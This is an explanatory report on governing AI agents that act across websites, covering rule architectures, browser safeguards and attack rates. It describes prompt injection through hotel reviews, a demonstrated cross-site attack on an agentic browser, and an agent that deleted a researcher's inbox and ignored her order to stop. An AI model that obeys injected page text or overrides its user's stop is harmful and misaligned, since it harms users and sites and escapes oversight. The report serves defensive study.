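# Governing autonomous AI agents that act across resources on the open Web

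## What a Web agent does, and where rules can be applied

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone by choosing its own actions. On the Web, a person can ask for a hotel room or a pair of shoes, and a program built on a language model will look for it, compare offers, fill in the forms and sometimes pay. By early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agents that typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser to order groceries and book flights, though *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025) still described their performance as unreliable. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by late October.

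Governing Web agents means limiting what they can do or holding someone responsible for what they did. The tools for this range from software settings to statutes. Governance is difficult because one task can take an agent through half a dozen websites whose owners set different rules and are subject to different laws, and no single authority oversees them all.

*User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), a note from the architecture group of the Web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), defines a user agent as any software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user. This includes ordinary browsers and generative AI systems that perform actions on request. The note says a user agent owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty, and should put the user first when interests conflict. W3C has not endorsed the note, but if agent makers follow it, a site that wants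 to keep agents out will have to rely on its own controls.

### Requests, responses and the parties involved

The Web works by request and response. A program, usually a browser, sends a request to a server, the computer that holds a site's pages or runs its software. The request contains an address and indicates whether the sender wants to read or change something there. The server sends back a page, a confirmation or an error.

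Agent software adds a loop to this exchange. It gives each response to a language model as text, page code or a screenshot, along with the user's goal and the steps so far. The model selects the next step, such as following a link, entering a date or pressing a button. The software then carries out that step, which usually produces another request. The loop continues until the model marks the goal as met or abandoned, or outputs a question for the user.

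Nobody writes out the sequence in advance, and it can change from one month to the next. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, reported on tests of browser agents that the consultancy Merj began in November 2025, and warned that a task an agent failed in December might succeed today, while a new model might fail in some new way. Safety test results for an agent therefore go out of date quickly. The loop stays the same, and a rule can act on it inside the agent, before the software carries out the model's choice; on the network, while the request is on its way; at the server, which can refuse the request; and afterwards, in any records the parties kept.

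A Web agent's actions involve several parties. The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent operator is the company or person that runs the agent and is responsible for its software, as Meta is for Muse. A site is a website together with the party that runs it and sets its rules.

Sites offer resources and services. A resource is anything with a Web address that an agent can read or change, such as a page, a file or an account. A service is a program that carries out an operation on request, such as making a booking or taking a payment. Rules about resources mostly concern who may read or change them, whereas rules about services must address what the operation commits people to. Layered architectures, such as the one in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022), build on such differences.

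An intermediary often sits between agents and a site, filtering traffic before it reaches the site's own server. The site chooses the rules, and the intermediary's machines apply them. Cloudflare, for example, offers site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026). Intermediaries already usually check signed requests, which carry a cryptographic signature that ties them to a published key. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that the site's own server can run this check, but in most deployments a proxy in front of it does.

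### Three places an agent can work from

In all three common set-ups, the model usually runs on the operator's computers. The set-ups differ in where requests to the site come from, which largely determines who can see the agent and who can stop it.

An agent can work in the user's own browser. Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude can drive Google's Chrome through an extension. The agent's requests come from the user's computer and connection, and carry the cookies by which sites recognise someone who has already logged in, so the agent looks very much like the customer to the site. The user can watch the agent work and close the window. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly report from a company that sells bot protection, found that between July and August activity in user accounts rose from 6.4% to 7.1% of agent traffic, while activity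 on login pages fell from 7% to 5.5%. HUMAN suggests that people prefer to sign in themselves and then let the agent carry on. This is a guess based on page categories rather than on asking users, but if it is right, many agents never pass through the login check.

An agent can also work in a browser on the operator's servers. Muse runs in a virtual machine in the cloud, and ChatGPT also has a cloud browser. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the traffic company DataDome sampled Muse's requests and found that 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. Site owners can see that such a request comes from a data centre, but they can no longer see the person behind it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) is about this problem. The operator has much more control than in the first set-up, because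 it owns the machine and can log or halt anything that happens there. Site owners have long treated home connections as probably human and data centres as probably hostile. This rule fails with agents because it admits an agent in a user's browser and turns away a paying customer's agent in the cloud.

Finally, an agent can call a service directly instead of going through a web page. It can use an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed format for one program to make requests of another, or a protocol designed for AI, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools. Shopping protocols let an agent use a store's checkout in this way. Of the three set-ups, this one gives the site the most control, because the site decides beforehand which operations are available and what information each requires. However, it works only where a site has built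 the interface.

Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a strategy paper for W3C's members, thinks it unlikely that MCP will ever reach as many places as websites do, although a year ago many people expected agents to rely mainly on direct calls. He argues that the browser already handles problems such as authentication and isolation, and that it lets a person step in. Sales data are consistent with his view. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers orders that agents placed with the fraud-prevention company's merchants, reports that 80% went through the stores' ordinary pages in the week of 23 November and 20% through a protocol. In early September, only 15% went through the stores' pages. Muse arrived in between and accounts for about half of the orders, so the change may reflect one product more than a settled preference. A company can also use both methods.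 In Forter's data, ChatGPT buys through a protocol, while ChatGPT Agent, from the same operator, fills in the store's forms.

### How much agents do, and how little they buy

Le Hegaret's paper collects the main traffic figures for 2026, with a warning that applies throughout this part: the figures come from companies that sell traffic management, each company sees only its own customers' sites, and the results are not directly comparable. They also under-represent Asia and the Pacific. More than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare's network in 2026 did not start with a human action, and daily requests from AI agents there grew by more than 1,700% in the year to September. On DataDome's network, AI of every kind made up 1.7% of requests in June. The Chinese security firm Ruishu puts AI agent traffic on its network at 8–12%. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that there is no standard way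 to measure bot traffic and that no provider can see the whole Web.

Part of the difficulty is that sources use the word "agent" for different things. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of a HUMAN report on 2025 traffic, separates agents from crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to train models, and from scrapers, which fetch data such as prices for immediate use. DataDome uses the term more loosely. It recorded nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter of 2026, but Pogorelec adds that two Meta crawlers sent almost half of them. Browsers controlled by agents, which are much closer to the subject of this report, sent 58.2 million requests in September. The larger number therefore greatly overstates how much traffic comes from agents carrying out tasks for users.

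HUMAN's monthly series covers only agents in the narrower sense. Its October edition, which Rijo summarises, shows traffic at 2.6 times the September level and roughly eight times the August level. It also shows a change in where agents run. In August, Comet and the Claude extension, which both run in the user's own browser, sent 63% of agent requests. In October, Muse sent 59% and ChatGPT Agent 16%. If nearly all of ChatGPT Agent's requests come from OpenAI's cloud browser, most of the traffic moved from users' computers to operators' servers in two months. This changes what sites can detect. It also means that the internal rules of Meta and OpenAI, whose products sent 89% of the requests, now apply to most of the agents in HUMAN's data.

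Most of this traffic is reading. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout, compared with 79% and 2.3% in June. The checkout share is a poor measure of how often agents buy something, because a single purchase may take dozens of page views and a visit to checkout may not end in a purchase. The amount agents spend is a better measure. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about one dollar for every two thousand of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same shopping days in 2025. Forter's merchants saw 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, but that growth started from almost nothing. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*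 (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults surveyed have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

Rules about paying govern a small part of what agents do now, but it is the part where a mistake costs the user money. Rules about reading govern nearly everything else.

### Stopping an action, or finding it afterwards

Rules take effect through enforcement or compliance checking. Enforcement prevents a forbidden action, as when an airline's server refuses every booking request without a valid login. Compliance checking examines afterwards whether an action followed the rules. The same airline might review a month of server logs, find that one agent requested fares every second in breach of the site's terms, and then close the account or write to the operator.

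Enforcement needs a control that the action must pass through, and a rule that the control can apply using the information it has. A server can check whether a login is valid, for example, but not whether the user would have preferred the later flight. Compliance checking handles less precise rules better because a person can consider all the circumstances. However, it needs a record of what was done and by whom, and it happens too late to prevent the action.

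Sites often block agents. HUMAN's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August, a record for the series. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose Labs, another seller of bot protection, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September.

### A trip to Singapore

The test case for each control from here on is an invented but ordinary errand. A user in Germany tells an agent run by a company in California to book a flight and a hotel in Singapore for at most $900 in total. The sums are realistic, since the average travel order that agents placed with Forter's merchants this autumn was $509. The agent uses more than one of the set-ups to complete the errand. At each step, the questions are who could have stopped the agent and who would know what it had done.

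1. The agent takes the instruction. Does anything hold it to $900 apart from the model's reading of the sentence, and who besides the user and the agent operator knows that there is a limit?
2. It reads public pages, among them fares, hotel descriptions and guests' reviews. Can a site that does not want agents recognise this one and turn it away? If a review contains text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, who would notice?
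3. It logs in to the user's airline account. Is the user's permission enough, or must the airline agree as well? Can the airline tell that software has come in and the customer has not?
4. It calls the airline's booking service. The login is valid, but what could show the service that the user wanted this flight at this fare?
5. It deals with the hotel's own booking agent. Two programs now exchange offers with no person present. Who keeps a record of the terms, and whom do they bind?
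6. It pays $520 to the airline and $430 to the hotel, which takes the trip $50 over the limit. Which of the parties was in a position to refuse the second payment?

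## Architectures that separate agents, resources and services

A software architecture defines a system's parts and how they may interact. For agents on the Web, it also determines where each rule belongs. On the Singapore trip, the airline accepts bookings only from people who have logged in, the user wants to spend at most $900, and consumer law may require the hotel to quote the full price. Different people set these rules, change them at different times and can check different facts. An architecture that separates agents from resources and services therefore attaches each rule to the part it governs.

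*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* sets out a detailed plan of this kind. Its nine authors come from three research fields that had drifted apart. Multi-agent systems research studies how independent programs coordinate. Semantic Web research develops ways to express the meaning of Web data so that programs can process it. The Web of Things applies Web standards to connected devices such as sensors and locks. The plan is a conceptual framework that leaves the choice of software to developers.

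### Three layers, each with its own kind of rule

The bottom layer contains things and services. A thing is a connected physical object, such as a freezer that reports its temperature. Resources and services share this layer because both are reactive, meaning they respond when called on and pursue no goals of their own. A policy is a rule attached to a resource or service that sets who may use it and how. It can also restrict what happens to the data afterwards, for instance to protect personal information or copyright.

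The middle layer consists of agents, both human and artificial. A hotel clerk who approves refunds therefore belongs to the same layer as a program that does so. Preferences govern these agents. A preference is something the user wants or refuses, which the agent holds and uses to guide its choices. Preferences range from privacy wishes to moral values.

The top layer consists of normative organisations, which group agents for a purpose and give them roles. Norms govern this layer. A norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition that a group, organisation or state sets for its members. An organisation's norms may be its own or come from the law. In this framework an organisation is purely virtual and cannot act, so its members write the norms, follow or break them, and punish violations.

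The paper uses both preferences and norms because a developer can set the preferences of the agents it builds, but not those of agents from unknown developers that join while the system is running. Norms are meant to govern the agents that the developer cannot control directly.

Agents also differ in what they can do with a norm. A norm-unaware agent cannot recognise one, so outside controls must make it comply. A norm-aware agent can choose whether to comply, weighing its goals against the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also help write and revise norms, because it can reason about the values they support.

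### What the layers may do to each other

Agents can read the state of a resource, operate a service and listen for events, such as a change of fare. A service may call another service, as when a booking service calls a payment service to charge a card, but only agents act on their own initiative. Agents can also interact with each other, either by exchanging messages or by observing the changes others make to a shared resource, such as a seat map that is filling up. An agent decides how to respond to a request, so its reply is harder to predict than a service's.

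Agents and organisations influence each other. The norms of an organisation shape its members' preferences, but an agent may decline to adopt a norm or propose a change, which a majority of the members might approve. Resources and services cannot change an organisation, although a service can adopt policies that reflect norms, and an organisation can take the state of a service into account, such as the number of rooms left. Organisations can also depend on one another, as a federation and its member states do.

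An agent can refuse a norm, but a service simply applies its policy. So if a norm must hold without exception, someone has to turn it into a policy on a service the agent cannot avoid. For example, the paper says service policies should enforce a cap on how many agents may take a certain role.

### A vaccination centre

A COVID-19 vaccination campaign illustrates the framework. John lives in one state and his clinic is in another. He wants an early appointment because he cares for a vulnerable relative. Vaccine is scarce, the eligibility rules change often, and thawed doses spoil quickly.

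The vaccination centre is an organisation that publishes its roles and norms as a machine-readable Web resource. John's assistant agent reads this and decides to take the role of patient assistant, which obliges it to give access to his medical data. That may conflict with his privacy preferences. An agent in the role of collector then checks whether he is eligible. If he is not, John's agent can argue for an exception, and an agent in the role of organiser can grant it, refuse it or change the norm. In the bottom layer, the cold store's policies allow it to release doses only to authorised staff.

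The rules forbid the physician's agent to favour close relatives, but when a dose of vaccine is about to expire, medical ethics counts against wasting it. The agent may then decide to break the rule and prepare a defence in case the organisation wants to punish it. Norms that agents can break leave room for this judgement, but a policy on the freezer does not, because it can check who is opening the door but not whether the dose would otherwise be wasted.

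The scenario suits the framework because the centre's developers control most of the agents, everyone involved has a reason to join, and a state health service oversees the arrangement.

### The same layers on the trip

The trip to Singapore fits the three layers less neatly. The bottom layer contains the fare pages, the user's airline account, the booking service and the payment services. The middle layer contains the user, the agent and the hotel's booking agent. The top layer contains the airline's frequent-flyer programme, the card network and three countries, Germany, the United States and Singapore, whose laws may conflict.

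The $900 limit is a preference. The airline and the hotel each have a policy that requires a valid card. The agent's card is valid, so its payments of $520 to the airline and $430 to the hotel both go through. The trip costs $950, and neither seller has broken a policy or a norm. The limit existed only in the agent layer, and neither seller had a copy of it. To enforce it, somebody would have to turn the preference into a policy, for instance on a payment card that declines any charge taking the total above $900. The framework makes it easy to see that this step is missing but has no procedure for carrying it out.

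### Six research problems

The paper ends with six research challenges. Its maturity scale has three levels: nascent problems, which need basic research; developing problems, where basic research has immediate practical uses; and practical problems, which are mostly engineering. Its remarks on existing work show how much was missing in 2022.

1. Norms have to become protocols. A norm states what ought to happen, whereas programs exchange messages, so a developer must work out which sequences of messages comply. Most existing work dealt with simple requests and responses and restricted exchanges among three or more parties. Newer languages could cover every permitted sequence, but their protocols can grow very large, and methods for verifying them were only emerging.
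2. Agents have to find organisations on the Web, learn their norms and perhaps belong to several at once. Setting up organisations while a system is running was also an emerging line of research.
3. An agent should weigh norms against its own goals and beliefs and explain the result. The most popular design for agents that reason with explicit symbols, called belief-desire-intention, offers no guarantee of how long a decision will take.
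4. Norms change, and someone must govern the change. Researchers typically count a norm as established once 90% of the agents have adopted it. How to revise a whole body of norms without introducing contradictions remained an open problem. Agents might also change norms faster than a human overseer can evaluate the changes.
5. Norms and beliefs conflict. John may need a second dose in a state whose rules differ from those where he had the first. Researchers have long studied formal argument as a way to settle such conflicts, but a proposed standard format for exchanging arguments had found little adoption.
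6. The technologies have to fit together. Web of Things standards were closest to industrial use, while tools for programming agents had remained largely academic. The authors suggest either adopting a complete agent framework, at a high technical cost, or building only the most useful concepts into mainstream programming languages.

The last two problems affect all of the other four. A norm makes little difference if no widely used software can read it, however well it is formalised.

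### Norms at a Web address

*Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) addresses where an organisation's norms should be located. Padget and Singh worked on both this paper and the 2022 framework. The paper defines an institution as a consistent set of norms that work together, and examines which ordinary Web component could embody one.

The paper's example is organ donation in Spain. Agents acting for hospitals ask each other for organs, receive offers, and confirm or reject them. One norm, meant to keep allocation fair, forbids a hospital from confirming an offer if it has already received one with a better match quality for the same request. The norm is written in a formal language that a monitoring program can process. If a hospital breaks it, the program records a violation, and the institution may reject the hospital's future requests.

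Developers could build this norm into every agent in advance, but then nobody could punish a violation while the system was running, and changing the norm might require changing all the agents at once. The paper describes four alternatives.

A read-only server publishes the norms at a Web address, and agents fetch them periodically. This lets the institution change its norms at any time, but it cannot see whether agents follow them.

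A read-write server also keeps records. An agent might need a new certificate for every offer it confirms or rejects, so that the server builds up a history and can deny certificates to violators. The server still does not see the negotiation. Denying a certificate penalizes a violator only if the other hospital insists on one, which may be why the paper's comparison lists this design as having memory but not a guaranteed power to punish.

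A proxy is a server that all messages must pass through. It can follow the whole negotiation, attach certificates for agents that behave well and turn a forbidden confirmation into a rejection. Replacing the read-write server with a proxy requires no changes to the agents. Of the four designs, only the proxy guarantees that the institution can update norms, keep records and impose sanctions.

Finally, the institution can itself be an agent that sends and answers requests. Other agents can then hold it to account, for instance by disputing a decision when an organ fails to arrive in time. However, they do not have to send their messages through the institution, so its power to monitor and punish them depends on how they behave.

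The same options would exist for hotels. A trade association might have a norm that no agent may hold two refundable rooms for one traveller on the same night. With a read-only server, the agent could read this norm and ignore it. With a read-write server, a hotel could ask for a certificate, and the server's records would show that the agent had already obtained one for that night. A proxy would stop the second booking from reaching the hotel, but its owner would learn where all the travellers were staying.

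In each design, stronger enforcement requires more traffic to pass through one place. Charpenay and colleagues accept that even decentralised governance needs some point of decision. They also consider a federation of institutional servers, which would be less centralised but might delay sanctions. A proxy can send agents elsewhere at any time, but adding a proxy later is difficult because agents that are used to dealing with each other directly would all have to be rebuilt. Intermediaries already act as proxies on much of the Web, but they apply each site's own rules rather than norms that a community of agents has agreed on.

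The paper leaves open how one institution should connect to another, and who should govern the institutions.

### Earlier networks of agents

Both proposals rely on software from different makers interpreting the same formal rules, and earlier projects that did so faded. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, standardised a language in which every message was a typed act, such as a request or a statement, with formal conditions for its use. According to a draft report by W3C's WebAgents community group, AgentCities, the network built on FIPA's standards, grew from 41 agent platforms in 21 countries in 2002 to 160 platforms by 2005. The network then declined as industry turned to Web services. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) adds that FIPA's long, stateful dialogues suited the Web badly,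 because a Web server normally treats each request separately. Even agents that followed the standards needed further agreements before they could work together.

The Semantic Web, which Tim Berners-Lee and two colleagues proposed in 2001, instead put the meaning into the data, so that agents could reason over machine-readable descriptions on Web pages. By 2006, Berners-Lee accepted that the idea was largely unrealised. Describing everything was expensive, and nobody had a business reason to pay for it. Programs that drew logical inferences also could not handle the errors and contradictions on real pages. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a related attempt to have sites state their privacy practices in machine-readable form, was obsolete by 2018. Parts of the Semantic Web survived. By 2016, more than 31% of Web pages carried labels from a shared vocabulary called Schema.org.

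Petrova and colleagues see this history as a single shift, in which the work of establishing meaning moved from the agent platform to the data, and then to the language model. They believe the main bottleneck was that agents were not capable enough to make complicated standards worth adopting. If so, better agents may revive some of these ideas, but the problem of who pays to write and maintain formal norms would remain.

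### Architectures for language-model agents

More recent architectures start from the software that companies already run. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides that software into three layers. Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Microsoft, which may explain its emphasis on business systems.

The protocol layer contains the formats agents use to connect to other software, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. It also includes AGENTS.md, a text file that describes a project's conventions, limits and approval rules for visiting agents. The systems layer covers what an operator needs to run agents: software that coordinates several of them, registries that list their abilities, and gateways that translate between protocols and apply rules. The services layer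 covers how people find, combine, price and trust what agents offer.

The three 2026 layers divide up engineering work, whereas the layers of the 2022 framework divide up rules by what they govern. One agent therefore appears in all three layers, and no layer is reserved for norms that a group sets for its members. Governance mostly means what an operator can do within its own systems, such as keeping records, restricting privileges and capping costs.

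Xiong and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol can describe what a tool does but does not establish that a particular use is authorised or safe, so the application around the model has to check. A2A lets agents hide their plans, tools and instructions from each other, which protects a supplier's methods but makes it harder to audit agents and assign liability. In one of the paper's examples, a coordinating agent asks another for a financial risk assessment and receives "Low Risk". The protocols give it no way to demand proof of which data the other agent examined. They also have no built-in way to undo half-finished work. If the Singapore hotel booking fails after the agent has paid for the flight, recovering the fare depends on the airline's refund rules. The paper reviews documents and designs and does not measure how running systems perform, so it is better evidence of what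 the protocols lack than of how often these gaps cause problems.

The WebAgents group's draft report is closer to the older tradition. It defines an agent as something that observes its surroundings and keeps acting on them to reach its goals, which excludes a language model that has tools but no goals of its own. The group wants everything in the system, including agents and tools, to have a Web address. It also wants other parts to be discoverable through links from a starting page, and agents to be able to subscribe to changes that concern them. Addresses matter for governance because a norm must specify which agents it binds. W3C's draft notes that A2A identifies agents by readable names and provider details, which are not unique across the Web.

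Slides from W3C's *Autonomous Agents on the Web (WebAgents) Community Group* (2026) list a chapter on policies, norms and accountability in the report, but the draft chapter contains little more than a heading and the names of two candidate standards. The *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* has a narrower mission, which is to let site operators publish machine-readable policies for AI agents. This corresponds to the bottom layer of the 2022 framework. W3C hosts both groups, but their work does not necessarily represent the views of its members or staff.

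| Architecture | What counts as an agent | Where rules are held | Who enforces them | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* | A person or program that pursues its own goals | Policies on resources and services, preferences in agents, norms in organisations | Services apply policies; member agents uphold norms | A procedure for turning a preference into a policy |
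| Charpenay and colleagues | A program that acts for someone and may break norms | In a server, a proxy or an agent that embodies the institution | That component, as far as it can see and block traffic | How institutions connect, and who governs them |
| Xiong and colleagues | A program built on a language model that plans, uses tools and delegates | In text files, applications and gateways | The operator's software and human approvers | Proof of what another agent did, and a way to undo partial work |
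| W3C's draft report | An entity that perceives and acts over time in pursuit of goals | Undecided; governance would be part of the agents' shared environment | Undecided | Most of the chapter on policies, norms and accountability |

### Where the separation comes under strain

The older designs treat a rule as a distinct kind of input that an agent can recognise and weigh. A language model receives the user's instruction, the airline's terms and a guest's review all as text. The WebAgents draft describes classical agents as having separate components for perception, communication and decisions, whereas many language-model agents handle perception and communication within the decision component. The $900 limit is then not protected from the other text, and a sentence planted in a review could lead the agent to exceed it.

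Language models also remove an obstacle that held back the Semantic Web, the need to translate content into logic. An agent can read a hotel's cancellation terms in plain English, but nobody can verify how the model has understood them.

The 2022 framework already contains a partial answer, although it was not written with language models in mind. It prescribes no design for agents and allows for norm-unaware ones that outside controls keep in line. The monitoring program in the organ example likewise checks messages without access to an agent's reasoning. This works well for the airline's booking service, where requests have fixed fields for the date, fare and passenger. It works less well for the exchange with the hotel's agent, which may take place in free text that the monitor would itself need a language model to interpret. Outside controls also cannot replace the physician's agent,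 which understood a norm and had a reason to break it.

The line between agents and services is blurred as well. The hotel's "booking service" may be a language model that bargains. Xiong and colleagues warn that presenting such a program as an ordinary service hides how variable it is. They model a task as a graph that grows while the agent works. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human check, with an expected cost, an expected delay and a probability of success. The operator looks for a way of choosing steps, π, that solves

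minimise E[C(π)], subject to P(L(π) ≤ Lmax) ≥ 1 − δ and E[Q(π)] ≥ Qmin.

Here C is the cost of running the agent, L is the time taken, Q is the success rate, and δ is the accepted risk of missing the deadline. Lmax and Qmin are the limits promised to the customer. The formula minimises the average cost but sets no ceiling for a single run, so an agent can still get stuck in a loop and spend its budget without finishing. The paper calls for services of this kind to disclose their cost, uncertainty and limits.

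The layers of the 2022 framework can be read as ways of organising software that need not match separate machines. On this reading, one program may contain both agents and services, and its published description can mark which parts are autonomous. The hotel could offer its list of available rooms as a service and its negotiator as an agent. But the hotel would write that description itself, and a caller that cannot see inside the program could not check it.

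In the near-term design that Xiong and colleagues find most credible, agents coordinate the work while conventional software executes trades, keeps accounts and updates records. An airline could follow this pattern by using a model to discuss fares and a separate service to issue tickets, so that ticketing follows the same policy every time. The airline would have to choose to build this separation, and a visiting agent cannot rely on other companies having done the same.

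The organisation layer faces the strongest objection because it depends on agents joining organisations. John's agent acquired its obligations by taking a role in the vaccination centre, but the trip agent doesn't join an organisation when it opens a hotel's page, and the open Web has no process for admitting agents. The 2022 paper acknowledges that finding organisations and regulating entry to them are unsolved problems. It also includes laws among the norms an organisation can adopt, and laws apply without anyone having to join. But they bind the user and the agent operator, who may be in different countries and may not know what the agent did.

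Certificates could substitute for admission. An agent that belongs to no organisation would still need a certificate to confirm a booking, provided that every hotel required one. If even a few hotels waived the requirement to win business, agents could get around it.

Recruiting agent operators as members may be more realistic than recruiting individual agents. Meta's and OpenAI's products sent 89% of the agent requests in HUMAN's October data, so most of that traffic could come under common norms if those two companies joined. Unlike a program that visits a site once, an operator has a lasting business that sanctions can hurt. But the two companies would have a great deal of influence over the norms, and people who run agents on their own computers would remain outside.

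## Limits built into the agent itself

An agent operator can restrict its own agents without joining an organisation or asking any site for help, because its software can block a step the model has chosen, or stop and ask the user. Browser makers can do the same when an agent works inside their browser.

Some of these limits are enforced by ordinary code, which gives the same result every time. For example, code can stop the agent from opening any site on a list of banking sites until the user agrees. Other limits depend on a language model, either because the operator has trained or instructed the agent's model to follow a rule, or because a second model judges the first one's choices. These limits hold most of the time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm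 before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only part of the model's input, and no code required her approval before a deletion.

A rule in code can also depend on a model for its input. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and then applies the user's rule for that consequence. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through because the model had mislabelled them.

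### From the instruction to the user's approval

Google's Chrome browser combines most of the known controls. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes them for the Chrome security team. On the Singapore trip, the full design would handle the flight like this:

1. The user types the request. The agent's main model, the planner, proposes opening the airline's site.
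2. A gating function checks whether that site is relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted Web content, so a page cannot mislead it directly. If the site passes, Chrome adds it to one of two lists: sites the agent may only read, and sites where it may also click and type. A separate check in code restricts any address the model has composed itself to known public ones, because an address can carry private data out.
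3. The page loads and its content goes to the planner, without embedded frames, such as advertisements, from sites outside the lists. Meanwhile a classifier scans the page for text that targets the agent, and can stop the agent from acting on it.
4. Chrome asks the user before it signs in with a saved password. The model has no direct access to the stored password.
5. The planner proposes selecting the $520 fare. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposed action with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The critic receives only a summary description of the action and no unfiltered page text. After a rejection the planner tries something else, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
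6. At the payment page the agent pauses. The user approves the purchase or completes it personally.

Some of these steps are firmer than others. The password request and the list of sensitive sites, such as banks, are implemented in code. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", because software first has to recognise that a click commits the user to something. The first release also had a simpler version of step 2, which tracked only the sites where the agent may act. Google Cloud describes the same critic and site limits for auto browse, Chrome's feature for carrying out tasks.

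None of the six steps tracks total spending. A $430 hotel room fits the goal of booking a hotel, so the critic is unlikely to reject it. The user receives one request for $520 and later another for $430. Unless the payment card has a spending limit, the user has to notice that the total is too high.

### Prompt injection when an agent visits many sites

Prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably tell the user's request from other text. The misleading text may come from someone who controls none of the sites involved, such as a hotel reviewer. Anthropic says browsing makes the problem worse because every page, embedded document, advertisement and script may carry instructions, and because a misled browser agent can take many kinds of action.

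An agent that works across several sites also bypasses a long-standing browser protection. The same-origin policy prevents a script on a hotel's page from reading the user's airline account, but an agent's job may involve reading the hotel's page and then acting in the airline account with the user's rights. Le Hegaret's strategy paper for W3C compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an older type of attack in which a stranger's code runs with a visitor's rights. According to the summary of the paper in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (Cornelißen, 2026), the same-origin policy does not help here because the attack comes through the agent itself. Malicious instructions on the hotel's page may therefore harm the airline, even though the airline's own pages were clean.

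*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that they separate sites in very different ways. In the least restrictive browsers, a malicious site that succeeded with a prompt injection could use the agent to take content from another site or forge the user's actions there. The study demonstrated a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and found that several others met the preconditions for one. These results show that such attacks are possible, but provide little evidence of how often they happen to users.

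Chrome's lists of sites would limit the damage in such a case. If a hotel review misled the agent, the agent still could not reach the user's bank, provided the gating function had kept the bank off the lists. It could still act on the airline's site, because the trip requires it to.

### Training and filtering

One main defence tries to make the model better at ignoring instructions injected into web pages. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that steers the model towards instructions from the user and the system and away from those on the page. Filters are separate classifiers that look for injected instructions and block the resulting action. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with a filter called Prompt Shields.

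These methods suit open-ended browsing because they leave the agent free to respond to whatever it finds. However, they rely on a model's judgement about text, so they make failures less frequent but can't guarantee that the agent will handle any given page safely. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The rates have fallen a long way during 2026. The table covers models from Anthropic, which breaks its results down in unusual detail.

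| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

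The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of the system card Anthropic released in February. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to another. The Decoder reports the results from Gray Swan, an outside security firm. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic called its score on the Gray Swan test the best yet, and Opus 5 has since improved on it. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the model's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection, including in browser use.

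The number of attempts matters because an attacker can try again, and each agent that visits a popular page gives malicious text there another chance to work. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the single-attempt rate of 17.8%, that would reach 86% after ten attempts. The rate for Opus 4.6 was 78.6% after 200, so attacks must have succeeded mostly in certain scenarios and kept failing in others. Tests therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly, because this formula cannot reliably predict their success from a single-attempt rate.

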